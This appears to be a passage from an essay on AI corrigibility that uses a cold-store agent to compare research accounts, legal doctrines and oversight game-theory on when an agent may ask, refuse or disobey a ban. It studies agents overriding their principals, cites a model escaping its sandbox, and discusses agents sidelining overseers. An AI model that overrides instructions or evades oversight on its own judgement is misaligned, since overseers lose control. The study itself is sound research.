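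The same thing can happen in the cold store on a smaller scale. Suppose that after keeping the owner's accounts for ten years, the agent is 99.9% sure that she cares only about money. She refuses a profitable sale, and the agent thinks a refusal is nine times as likely if she has some other reason. The odds that she cares only about money fall from 999 to 1 to 111 to 1. The agent is still 99% sure, so it treats her refusal as a mistake. If each refusal counts as separate evidence, she would have to refuse four times before the agent thought another reason more likely than not. If the agent had ruled out other reasons entirely at the start, no number of refusals would change its mind.

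### The assistance-game reply

This argument is directed at assistance games, in which an AI has to infer a person's goal from her actions, as in the off-switch game. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange on this subject between Stuart Russell, who founded a Berkeley research centre that develops assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors.

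Russell thinks the critics have assumed their conclusion. An AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every acceptable goal a probability of zero from the start. With broader starting beliefs, it would remain unsure, so it would act cautiously and ask permission. He also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action. The AI can propose it and let the human say no, and by the logic of the off-switch game, it should do so unless it already knows what she will decide. He thinks some errors in the AI's learned goal would be tolerable. If that goal still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than they would be on their own.

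Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can write today would leave the AI, at that point, with an average goal far from what they want. Russell says it is still progress to specify how an AI should learn human values instead of listing them, just as it is progress to write a correct square-root algorithm even though nobody can compute the root of a trillion-digit number in their head. Yudkowsky agrees, but says this brings nobody closer to an AI that accepts correction. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correcting, but if the programmers had left out one line, the AI would not let them put it back.

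The post sides with neither man and treats the main question as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Russell's reply works only if the agent's starting beliefs allow for whatever the principal really cares about. That condition is demanding, since Milli and colleagues' robots did badly when their models lacked a feature that mattered to the human. But neither position permits the agent in the cold store to ignore the owner. Russell's agent would propose the sale and wait for her answer, and Yudkowsky would not trust an agent that had stopped asking. The agent's belief that it has nothing left to learn from her is therefore a poor reason to override her.

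### Four accounts of what to do with new information

Researchers have proposed several ways to make an agent accept correction without relying on its wish to learn. All of them require the agent to stop when its owner tells it to, but they differ on what it may do before she says anything.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in a post called *Corrigibility*, proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it stay correctable. It shuts down when she presses the off button because she wants it to, not because it has learned anything from the press. When it learns something new, it considers how happy she would be with each action it could take.

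He expects such an agent to correct itself over time. Even if it knows her preferences only roughly, it knows that she would like it to understand them better. Designers therefore don't have to get the agent exactly right, since any agent that starts close enough will move closer. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because that serves values it shares with her. A slight difference in values would turn that agent into her adversary, and he thinks the same could happen in an assistance game if the agent's method of inferring her values were slightly wrong.

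Christiano's agent still has to predict its principal's reactions, but he thinks the most important predictions are easy. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person to know that she wants it to turn off when she presses "off" and doesn't want it to lie to her. Yudkowsky worries that a system could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave very differently once it is more intelligent. Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky's assumptions about how corrigibility would be built into the system's reasoning. But he grants that if an agent has to learn to be corrigible, its learning can fail in unfamiliar situations, and being corrigible won't protect it against that.

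*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) is a research proposal to make corrigibility an agent's only goal. Everything the agent does should help its principal understand, guide and correct it. Potham and Harms explain the idea through dozens of short cases written for AI models to learn from.

One of these closely resembles the cold store. An agent notices that a refrigerator door is open and the food inside is getting warm. The principal may have left the door open on purpose to warm the food, but she can do that later, and spoilage can't be reversed. The agent closes the door and tells her, in case her reason was urgent. No instruction forbids this, so the agent is filling a gap rather than overriding her.

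Potham and Harms expect an agent that has been given an instruction to follow it and report what it knows. In one case, a principal orders a new control algorithm for the company's manufacturing robots. The agent predicts that the algorithm will raise output but also increase defects. It installs the algorithm, sends her the figures and is ready to switch back. In another case, an agent with orders to minimise shipping costs finds a saving of 15% that would make deliveries 5% slower. It decides against the change for the customers' sake and informs the management. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, even though the agent was open about it, because the agent itself weighed the saving against the slower deliveries.

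An agent can also fail by obeying silently. For example, an AI ordered to make a factory more efficient raises the operating temperature without consulting anyone, and the machinery breaks down within a week. By contrast, an agent that finds a toxic by-product building up in a factory tells the principal, even though it suspects he will order it to ignore the problem. It explains the options and their likely consequences, then leaves the decision to him.

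Following these cases, the agent in the cold store would move the goods to the neighbour's store, much as the other agent closed the refrigerator door, and tell the owner. Neither selling the goods nor letting them spoil is easy to undo, so the preference for reversible steps doesn't decide between them. But selling also breaks an order, and Potham and Harms think that disobeying even once takes away some of the principal's power to correct the agent. So the agent would probably hold the goods and keep trying to reach the owner.

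**Nayebi.** Nayebi gives his agent five separate objectives. In order of weight, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a single round of his version of the off-switch game, the agent scores 1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down without asking. One of the conditions on the weights is

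$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the weight on deference, $\alpha_3$ on truth, $\alpha_4$ on caution and $\alpha_5$ on the task, and $B$ is the largest payoff or loss that the task can bring. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains $2\alpha_1$. The most it could gain on the other three by not waiting is $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, which is always less. No value of $p$ would therefore lead it to sell without asking.

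The drawback of this certainty is that the agent has to ask the owner even when her mistakes make asking a poor choice. More generally, Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still leave the human worse off, or benefit her without being corrigible. To prove that his own agent benefits her on average, he has to assume that she rejects every proposal that looks worse to her than rejecting it, that switching the agent off isn't harmful on average, and that she always replies. His proof therefore doesn't cover an owner who can't reply because she is at sea.

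In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson takes any ordinary goal and changes how it scores actions. The agent first gets a way to reject corrections without losing anything. Each action's score is then what the agent would expect to achieve if it rejected corrections, so it gains nothing by tampering with the off switch. The agent also gets a small bonus for accepting corrections. It considers only the score of its next action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

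Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent, disabling the off switch subtracts 5, the bonus is 1, and the human will tell the agent to stop.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and ignore her | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the switch alone and obey her | 0 | 101 |
| Disable the switch, ready to ignore her | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the switch, ready to obey her | 95 | 96 |

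Under the original goal, the agent does best by ignoring her, or by disabling the switch if it could not ignore her. Under the transformed goal, it does best by leaving the switch alone and obeying.

Hudson tested the idea in two small simulated worlds, neither of which involved a language model. In the first, agents had to cross tiles that might send a shutdown order. One tile sent legitimate orders and another sent improper ones, and agents could disable either or both. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper one, as Hudson intended, while agents with other goals almost never did. In the second world, Hudson tested whether agents would accept a new goal. The transformed goal again did best, but a large reward for accepting the change also worked well.

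Hudson's agent accepts correction, but its design doesn't require it to wait for any. If its ordinary goal favours a sale at $p = 0.88$, it can sell, as long as it lets the owner stop it. Hudson acknowledges that somebody has to send the correction and that an agent may do permanent harm first. The scoring penalises avoiding correction only when the agent gives something up to do so. The agent gives up nothing by keeping quiet about an alarm, so the transformed goal alone gives it no reason to ring the owner.

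| Account | Can the agent sell at $p = 0.88$ without asking? | What would make it tell the owner about the alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Only if it predicts that she would approve | It expects her to want to know |
| Potham and Harms | Probably not, because she gave an order | Telling her helps her to correct it |
| Nayebi | No, if she can answer | It has to ask before acting, and any message must be true |
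| Hudson | Yes, if its ordinary goal favours the sale | Only its ordinary goal |

Hudson's account needs a further limit if the owner has banned sales because she distrusts the agent's judgement. Nayebi's is the easiest to check from outside, since the owner only has to see whether the agent asked. Potham and Harms give the most useful advice about a breakdown, but the agent has to judge what helps the owner correct its behaviour, and their cases include no formula for doing so.

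### Apples on Monday, oranges on Tuesday

So far, the owner has given one order and said nothing since. Now suppose a principal tells her agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The agent should obviously buy oranges, but it is hard to explain why.

If a principal asks for apples on Monday and for oranges instead on Tuesday, the agent should buy oranges, because on Tuesday she can know about Monday's order and mean to replace it, whereas on Monday she couldn't have known what she would say on Tuesday. Lawyers have a similar principle, that a later statute repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it. But the agent should buy oranges even if she has forgotten why she wanted apples, or that she ever asked for them. This is a better reason than saying that only her present self has authority, since every order takes time to arrive and an agent that obeyed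 only her present self would never do anything. It is also better than saying that she usually knows more on Tuesday than on Monday. People forget things, and she will probably know more still on Wednesday, which would give the agent an excuse to ignore her on Tuesday too.

The most convincing explanation for why an agent should put its principal's latest order first is that otherwise she could not correct it. If it always gave priority to her first order, changing her mind would have no effect. Following the order she had given most often would be almost as bad. After she had asked for apples on 364 days and oranges on one, she would need to ask for oranges another 364 times to get any. On this explanation, the latest order doesn't have to take effect instantly, because she can still correct an agent that takes an hour to change course, though not one that takes a century.

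This explanation doesn't help an agent that wants to sell the goods, because the owner has not corrected Monday's ban. The agent might argue that she would lift the ban if she knew about Thursday's alarms, and that its estimate of her wishes should replace her order. But if such an estimate can replace an order, then her orders are only one kind of evidence about her wishes, and the agent might learn more from her letters and bank statements. It could then prefer its own conclusion to her next order too, which leads back to fully updated deference.

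Agency law seems to require such an estimate of the principal's present wishes, but only for interpreting her orders, and the agent must base it on what she has communicated. An agent that knows the ban covers breakdowns still has to obey it. The law can also tolerate some bad guesses, because a principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, who can seldom prevent it. Corrigibility theorists are worried about agents that could prevent their principals from taking such measures.

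Christiano's agent also guesses what the overseer wants, so the theorists don't all reject guessing. But some guesses require more knowledge of the owner than others. The agent could correctly guess that she wants it to stop when she says "stop" while knowing almost nothing about her. It would need to know about her insurance, her customers and her promises to guess that she would lift her ban if she knew about two alarms.

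### Whether she can bind the agent against herself

Suppose the owner says, "Sell nothing, even if I ring and tell you to." On Thursday she rings and tells the agent to sell. If it refuses, it follows her earlier instruction but also prevents her from correcting it. It is an open question whether a corrigible agent can accept such an order, but the reasoning about apples and oranges suggests that it should not treat the order as permanent.

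The agent can still respect her reason for giving the order. If she was worried that a buyer would imitate her voice, the agent can ask for proof that she is the caller. If she gave the order because she knows she panics when prices fall, the agent could remind her of what she said, wait an hour, ask again, and sell if she still wants to. This would delay the sale but leave the decision with her, provided the goods can wait an hour.

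In a milder version that Potham and Harms discuss, a principal complains that her agent bothers her with trivial reports, such as having closed the refrigerator door, and tells it to be quieter. Simply obeying might leave her with less control than she wants, so when she has time, the agent asks her which matters should reach her immediately, which can wait and which it can just write down. An owner who says "Don't ring me while I'm away" could avoid losing some goods by having the same conversation before she leaves.

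An owner who wants to bind herself can give the keys to someone who isn't her agent. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader asks whether AI systems could ever make binding agreements if the people they work for can override them. A reply treats these as separate problems, because people can make a commitment binding by other means, such as a court, and then delegate to an AI that remains correctable.

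### The rules that AI companies publish

In cases like that of GPT-5.5 and the dishonest founder, the published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI tell a model to refuse or raise concerns, not to act alone. This distinction works well for an order to do something. If the owner told the agent to sell spoiled goods as fresh, it could refuse and the goods would stay unsold. The distinction works less well for a ban on selling, because the agent can only refuse to follow the ban by selling the goods, which is acting alone. Under such rules, the agent can object to the ban but must leave the goods in the store unless the owner changes her mind.

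OpenAI's ranking of platform, developer and user also limits when a later order can replace an earlier one. A user can change her own request from apples to oranges, but she can't override a developer's earlier rule against buying fruit.

### When deference is the danger

In Critch and Krueger's example of a city's electrical grid, strict deference to one person could lead to many deaths. Hudson raises the related problem that society might come to depend on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on. The systems would still accept corrections, but people might have no good correction to give.

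The principal can also be the source of the harm. In one of Potham and Harms's cases, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns him that killing can't be undone and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when he insists. In another case, an agent accidentally discovers a chemical weapon and keeps it secret to protect the world. Potham and Harms count the secrecy as a failure of corrigibility. They accept that a corrigible agent can do unethical things, and they want safeguards around it, including certification for principals and technical limits on certain harmful actions regardless of orders. This concession is sensible, but it means they don't rely on corrigibility alone to make the agent safe.

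One way defenders of deference can answer the grid example is to make stopping safe. When Potham and Harms's agent is told to shut down while painting a car, it starts putting the brushes away and asks whether to stop at once or tidy up first. The system on the grid could hand control to human operators before it switched off. Carey and Everitt require an agent to ensure that people can shut it down without causing harm. But the agent mustn't be the only judge of how long a safe handover takes, because it could then delay the shutdown indefinitely.

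Another answer is that no single person should be the grid's principal. Potham and Harms describe an agent that works for a group. When one member orders it to shut down so that he can alter it, the agent sends an emergency message to the others, asks him whether he is sure, and then obeys. If members try to remove someone from the group, the agent refuses until everyone has understood and agreed. For the grid, requiring several people to approve a shutdown would protect the city from one reckless order, but it would also delay an urgently needed shutdown.

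*The Veto Variable* gives a reason to be careful about letting an agent disobey when it foresees a catastrophe, even if the agent has a good goal. An agent that wants everyone to flourish has no reason to kill people, but it may still have a reason to prevent the few people who can override it from using that power. If 10 people out of a million hold that power, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, harm to those 10 counts for only a hundred-thousandth of the total. An exception for catastrophes would give the agent a justification for sidelining them. The argument applies only to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected, and according to the preprint, nobody knows how common such agents are.

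The objection is much weaker for the cold store than for the grid. If the agent obeys the ban and the refrigeration has failed, the owner loses the 60 that the buyer would have paid, and she can give a different order next time. People in a city without power may not get that chance, so the grid's designers have far more reason to decide in advance who can give the order and what happens when someone gives it.

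## Choosing whether to ask, wait, refuse or act

An agent that respects these limits often has more than two courses open to it, and the best of them may not break any instruction. Suppose the agent in the cold store puts $p$ at 0.7 and finds out the following:

- The neighbour would store the goods for 10.
- An engineer can come tomorrow at no charge, while the goods are still sound, and settle whether the refrigeration works. There is a 20% chance that the buyer will have gone by then.
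- The owner has an even chance of answering a message in time. Sending one costs 5 in delay and disturbance.
- The buyer would accept a sale that the owner can cancel within two days for a fee of 8. She will know by then whether the refrigeration works.

| Course | Average gain over holding | What the owner can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Move the goods to the neighbour's store | 60 | Everything, because she still has sound goods |
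| Sell, with a right to cancel | 40 | Whether to cancel, for two days |
| Wait for the engineer, and sell if the refrigeration has failed | 34 | Whether to lift the ban, until the engineer comes |
| Ask, and sell if she doesn't answer | 31 | Whether to sell, if she answers in time |
| Sell at once | 30 | Only what to do with the money |
| Ask, and hold if she doesn't answer | 16 | Whether to sell, if she answers in time |
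| Hold and tell her nothing | 0 | Nothing in practice, because she doesn't know about the alarms |

Moving the goods is the best course, and the ban allows it. She keeps 100 minus the cost of the move, which is more than the 60 from selling if the move costs less than 40, whatever $p$ is. An agent that sells without considering the neighbour loses her 30 here, even if it has estimated $p$ carefully.

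Waiting for the engineer is better than selling at once if the chance of losing the buyer is below about 29%. At $p = 0.88$, that chance would have to be below about 9%, because the engineer would probably only confirm what the agent already believes.

The owner can't revise her instruction if she doesn't know that anything has changed. This is a drawback of the bottom row, which looks the most obedient because the agent keeps to the ban and contacts nobody.

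### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose that the neighbour's store is full, no engineer is free and the buyer wants a final sale, so the agent can only hold, sell or ask. The off-switch game assumed that asking has no downside. Let $c$ be what it costs to ask and $r$ the chance that the owner answers in time, and assume that her answers are always right. If she doesn't answer, the agent does whatever it would have done without asking. Asking is then the best course when

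$$r\Delta > c$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain from a correct answer, which is $60p$ up to $p = 0.4$ and $40(1-p)$ above it. With $c = 5$ and an owner who always answers in time, that gives a range for $p$ from about 0.08 to 0.875. Below the range a breakdown is too unlikely to be worth a call, and above it she would almost certainly say yes.

| How often she answers in time | What the agent does if she is silent | Asking is best for $p$ between |
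|---|---|---|
| Always | | 0.08 and 0.875 |
| Half the time | Acts on its own best estimate | 0.17 and 0.75 |
| Half the time | Holds | 0.17 and 0.5 |

If she answers less than about 21% of the time, asking isn't worth 5 at any value of $p$.

The last row shows that a "no reply means no" rule can discourage the agent from asking. Once the agent has asked, the rule prevents a sale the owner hasn't approved, but this means that asking puts the sale at risk. An agent that follows the calculation will therefore do better by selling without asking whenever $p$ is above 0.5. An owner who wants silence to mean no also has to forbid selling without asking.

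If the owner has an even chance of answering, the agent should ask her after the first alarm, before it favours disobeying her. Asking then, at $p = 0.28$, gains 3.4 on average after its cost and gives her longer to reply. Asking after the second alarm, when the agent favours selling, loses 2.6. Mirsky describes a similar case, in which a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for but detects that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot suggests another route at the turn instead of waiting until they reach the crossing.

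### The Oversight Game

The owner in these calculations only answers questions, but a real owner also has to decide how closely to watch the agent. *The Oversight Game* models that decision together with the agent's decision whether to ask. At each step an AI agent proposes an action and chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can substitute another action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead. The model gives her no way to stop an agent that plays, because it is meant to show when an agent would choose to ask without being forced to.

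The main result gives conditions under which the human need not worry about an agent that stops asking. If the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the switch can't make her worse off. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that each player's payoff $V$ has a shared part, $\Phi$, and a part that the player's own choices don't affect:

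$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}}, \qquad V_{\text{human}} = \Phi + U_{\text{human}}$$

$U_{\text{agent}}$ depends only on what the human does, and $U_{\text{human}}$ only on what the agent does. The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that $U_{\text{human}}$ doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

When the agent gains by switching to "play", the gain must come from $\Phi$, because $U_{\text{agent}}$ does not change. The human receives the same increase in $\Phi$, and by the second condition she loses nothing on $U_{\text{human}}$.

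The result depends almost entirely on its conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same payoff, which makes the result obvious because whatever is good for the agent is then good for the principal. The first condition fails if the agent works on commission, and the second fails if the principal likes to be consulted about her own goods whatever the outcome.

A weaker version still holds if the two payoffs never differ by more than $\delta$. The human then gains from any switch to "play" that the agent prefers by more than $2\delta$. If a commission makes the agent's payoff differ from the owner's by up to 6, she can be confident of gaining only from sales made without asking that the agent prefers by more than 12. In another version, each player's reward at each step can differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$, and the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$,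 where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a difference of only 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40.

A second result applies when both players share a reward that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. If the players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, one way of doing so uses the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce that oversight further without giving up safety. To use this result, a designer must be able to list the unsafe actions in each situation. If the owner of the cold store had been able to do that, she could have written a better instruction.

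The paper tests the idea in two settings. In the first, a simulated agent learned the quickest route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava on that route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the two avoided the lava completely, and the agent asked on about 28% of steps. In the second, two copies of a language model played the agent and the human in office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hadn't said for how long. On tasks they had not trained on, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7% respectively.

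These rates show that two models can learn when to involve each other if their training rewards them for it. But the experiment used a language model in place of a busy person, and review always led to a safe next step in these tasks. So it couldn't show what happens when the person reviewing a request doesn't understand why the agent sent it.

### Requests that nobody reads as warnings

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds that difficulty to the game. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The floor operator knows how much she values speed and safety, but she can't see the robot's sensor readings. The grab is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound. If a bracket has given way, the stack will probably topple, and the grab is worth −840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so by her reckoning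 the grab is worth

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

She would step in only if she thought a hazard more than about 34% likely.

This time the robot has detected a broken bracket. It can make the grab or ask for review, and asking costs 100. If the operator treats a request as routine, it doesn't change her estimate of 0.30, so she will approve the grab. The robot can predict that asking wouldn't stop the grab, so it makes the grab without asking, even though it has the same goal as the operator and its information shows that the grab is a mistake.

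If the operator instead understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the request alone, and she stops the grab. The robot isn't sure how she weighs safety against speed. But sending a request loses the two of them 100, and stopping a hazardous grab gains them 840 if she wants it stopped, so the robot should ask if there is more than about a 12% chance that she would. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. In the example, the robot puts the chance at 50%, and a shared understanding of what a request means gains them 96 per grab on average.

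Tong suggests making requests scarce so that they carry information. How scarce they must be depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose 2% of shelves are faulty and the robot always asks about those. The operator should step in on a request only if the robot asks about fewer than roughly 4% of the sound shelves. If it asks about more, she would be right to approve every request, including those about faulty shelves.

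This creates a problem for the advice to ring the owner after the first alarm. With two alarms in the store, at least one sounds in about six weeks of the year, and in about five of those weeks nothing is wrong. If every call is just "May I sell?", the owner will learn to say no without thinking. The agent can avoid this by telling her how strong its evidence is, for example "one alarm, probably false" or "both alarms, and the crates are warm". Tong's robot can't say anything so specific. The owner and the agent can also agree, before she leaves, on what a call at night will mean.

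Repetition also helps the operator in Tong's model, though she may learn through accidents. If the fault persists and the robot keeps grabbing, each grab has a 90% chance of causing an accident. Safe grabs never cause one, so she soon learns the truth. The robot can also send a request that it expects her to ignore, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong finds that this is better than never asking if the robot is confident enough that she would want to stop the grab. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round, the required chance that she would want to stop it rises from 12% to about 13%. But Tong is comparing this with an operator who never steps in. In the warehouse, the first accident would probably have taught her the same lesson without the request. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two.

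### Refusing, and doing what the principal forbade

Tong's robot has to either grab the item or ask. If it could leave the item on the shelf, this operator would avoid the accident whether or not she understood its requests. Refusing has the advantage that the principal doesn't have to answer or interpret anything, and she can usually still get what she asked for by insisting, doing it herself or sending someone else.

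Doing something the owner has forbidden, by contrast, often takes the choice away from her. Once the buyer has driven away with the crates, she can't reinstate her ban. This is the main reason to demand more evidence for a forbidden act than for a refusal, even when both would benefit her equally.

The difference between refusing and acting isn't absolute, though. Suppose she had told the agent to sell on Thursday, and it refuses because it has learned that prices are about to rise. She can overrule it and lose nothing if the buyer will come back on Friday, but if he won't, the refusal is as final as a sale would have been. Similarly, a surgeon's assistant who stops halfway through an operation can harm the patient. An agent should therefore consider what its principal will still be able to do afterwards, as well as whether it is acting or refusing.

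Mirsky sorts disobedience by how much the agent normally does without a person.

| Level | What the agent does without a person | An example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a fixed routine | Only apparent: a factory arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| 1 | Supports a person's work | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
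| 2 | Some well-defined tasks | A robot vacuum refuses to carry on because a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Everything, in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Everything, within constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Everything, in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

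A guide dog that refuses to step into the road is at level 2. When it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, it is at level 3, because it takes control of where they both go. Selling the goods would be closest to level 4, because the agent manages the store by itself and would be breaking a constraint on how it does so.

The scale helps clarify what disobedience would mean for a given system, but it is a poor guide to how serious an act is. The grammar checker is near the bottom, yet it does what the user has just refused, in a document where wording can have legal effects. The vacuum is one level higher and only stops. Mirsky also writes that at level 1 the user still decides whether to accept a correction, which is hard to reconcile with the grammar checker example.

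In 2025 Mirsky thought that disobedience at levels 4 and 5 was uncommon in existing systems because it requires more deliberation than they could manage. But deliberation may not be necessary, since an OpenAI model already broke its constraints when it got out of its sandbox to post test results.

Mirsky sets three conditions for research on this kind of disobedience. The agent should have a lasting mission and share its human teammates' objectives, its designers should clearly define where it may act alone, and people should keep ultimate control. Level 5, at which the agent rejects its mission, seems incompatible with the first condition. She also warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards, so this ability needs its own safeguards.

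### When the law allows disobedience

Under section 2320 of California's Civil Code, an agent "has power to disobey instructions" about the subject of the agency if disobeying is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to communicate with her (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, as of January 2026). Justia's *CA Civ Code § 2320* (2011) has the same wording and gives 1872 as the year California enacted it. Montana adopted nearly identical words in 1895, and Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2023) traces them to California's section and to the Field Civil Code, a nineteenth-century draft. Montana's section is an exception to the general rule that agents must stay within the authority they have (Montana Code Annotated's *Agent not to exceed actual authority*, 2025).

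The condition about time makes this rule stricter than the calculation of what a question is worth. At $p = 0.9$, with the owner reachable by telephone, the agent would do better on average by selling without asking, because a call costs 5 and a 10% chance of saving 40 is worth only 4. California's rule doesn't allow this, since there is time to call. Obeying the rule costs the owner 1 on average, and never more than 5 if she answers correctly and in time. It also protects her if the agent's estimate of 0.9 is wrong.

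"Clearly" also sets a higher standard than a positive expected gain. At $p = 0.41$, a sale gains only 1 on average, which is too little to be clear. The code sets no numerical threshold, but a single alarm couldn't meet the standard, and two independent alarms plausibly could. The rule applies only to the subject of the agency, so it wouldn't let the agent use the owner's bank account to buy a new compressor. It also permits the agent to disobey but doesn't require it.

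Under German and Swiss law, whether an agent may depart from its instructions depends on what the principal would approve of, while in California it depends on what is in her interest. Under *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, part of the German Civil Code, the agent may depart from them if it can assume that the principal would approve if she knew the facts. It must tell her first and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. The Swiss rule, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), allows a departure only if circumstances prevent the agent from getting her permission and it can safely assume that she would have given it.

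The two approaches can give different answers if the owner would rather lose the goods than let this buyer have them. A sale at $p = 0.88$ may still be in her financial interest, and an agent might try to defend it under California's wording. The agent couldn't defend the sale under the German or Swiss rule, because it knows she wouldn't approve. The European wording seems better for that reason. It requires the agent to guess what she would say, which worries corrigibility theorists, but the agent may act on its guess only when it can't get a real answer in time.

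Judges in common-law countries, such as England and Australia, developed a related doctrine called agency of necessity, under which one person can bind another in an emergency without any authority. Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency* lists four requirements:

1. Somebody has entrusted the person with their property.
2. There is a commercial necessity for the act or expense.
3. Contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult.
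4. The person acts in good faith in the owner's interest.

In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), a railway delivered a horse to a station, but nobody was there to collect it. The stationmaster sent it to a stable, and the court allowed the company to recover the stable's charges from the owner. The case fits the requirements well, but the owner hadn't told the railway not to use a stable, so the decision doesn't establish that necessity would also override an express ban.

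Cases on damaged cargo more closely resemble the cold store. *Moore v. Hill*, a US federal decision on OpenJurist, cites earlier rulings that a ship's master must, if possible, notify a cargo's owners before selling it. In one of these, a ship capsized at her wharf with a load of flour. The carriers could have telegraphed the owners, or sent a messenger who would have been back within 24 hours, but they sold the flour on their own authority. Although the flour was damaged, the rule required them to contact the owners first.

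Courts have sometimes been more generous about when a principal counts as out of reach. In April 1881, a Missouri man whose wife was ill sent his brother to fetch a Dr McCowen. The brother couldn't get him, so he brought a Dr Bartlett. The husband met Bartlett outside the house and told him that the trouble was over, and Bartlett later sued for his ten-dollar fee. The trial judge told the jury that Bartlett couldn't recover it, but the state's supreme court disagreed in *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888). Chief Justice Norton held that a new emergency can justify an agent taking on extraordinary powers if the agent acts in good faith and with sound discretion. He found such an emergency here because the brother had to choose between bringing another doctor and riding fourteen miles back for instructions.

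The case is weaker support for overriding an instruction than it appears. The husband had named one doctor but hadn't ruled out others, and Norton described the errand's purpose as getting a physician for a sick woman. On that reading, the brother carried out what the husband meant. Norton also thought the husband had virtually ratified the hiring by saying that he no longer needed a doctor, rather than that he had never sent for this one. The court didn't decide that Bartlett should be paid. It sent the case back for a jury, which would have had to weigh the brother's testimony that the doctor acted as if he was drunk and that the two had shared a bottle on the road.

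### Carrying out an override

Suppose the agent has good grounds to sell because both alarms have sounded, the owner isn't answering, and the buyer leaves in an hour. The agent still has to decide how much to sell and on what terms.

The agent should break the ban only as far as the emergency requires. If the neighbour has room for three quarters of the crates and charges 10, the agent can move those and sell the rest for 15. The owner ends up with 80 instead of 60, and the agent has broken her ban for only a quarter of the goods. A right to cancel the sale is also worth paying for. At $p = 0.88$, being able to cancel for a fee of 8 adds nearly 4 to the average value of the sale, so the agent could accept a price about 4 lower to get it. The right has this value only if the owner hears of the sale and finds out whether the refrigeration works before the right expires.

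The agent should tell her before it acts if it can, even if it doubts that she will see the message. A message such as "Both alarms have sounded. I will sell at five o'clock for 60 unless you tell me not to" gives her a chance to stop the sale. California requires this kind of notice from a factor, an agent who sells goods on consignment, even when the factor's own money is at stake. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2027*, a factor who has advanced money on the goods may sell them to recover it even if the principal has forbidden a sale at the market price, but must first give her reasonable notice that it intends to sell, and when and where.

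If the agent can't warn her, it should report the sale as soon as possible afterwards. *Agency without specific authorisation*, another part of the German Civil Code, requires this even of somebody who steps in to help without instructions. That person must then wait for the principal's decision unless waiting is dangerous. The report should say plainly that the agent broke the ban, and mention any commission, because an owner who reads only that her goods fetched 60 may not realise there is anything to ask about.

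Before anyone opens the compressor, the agent should write down what it knows. The record should include the time of each alarm, the agent's estimate of $p$ and the reasoning behind it, its attempts to contact her, and the alternatives it ruled out. Once an engineer has found a dead compressor, even an honest agent may remember being surer than it was, and a reviewer will want to separate what it knew from what it learned later. The agent should send a copy at once to the owner or to someone else who can keep it, because a record the agent can edit is much weaker evidence. It should also keep the thermometer log.

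When the emergency ends, the ban applies again. If a mechanic repairs the refrigeration on Friday and new goods arrive on Saturday, the agent may not sell them or invest the 60 in something more profitable. If the owner rings halfway through the sale and says stop, the agent should stop loading the crates, because there is now time to communicate. It should also ask her what to do if the refrigeration fails again. Otherwise, it will be much harder for the agent to say next time that it had no chance to ask.

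## Judging the override by what the agent knew

Suppose both alarms sounded on Thursday, the agent couldn't reach the owner, and it sold the goods. She comes home on Sunday to find the agent's report and 60 in the account. Nobody has opened the compressor yet. This is the best time for her to judge the sale, because she can see what the agent knew but not how things turned out.

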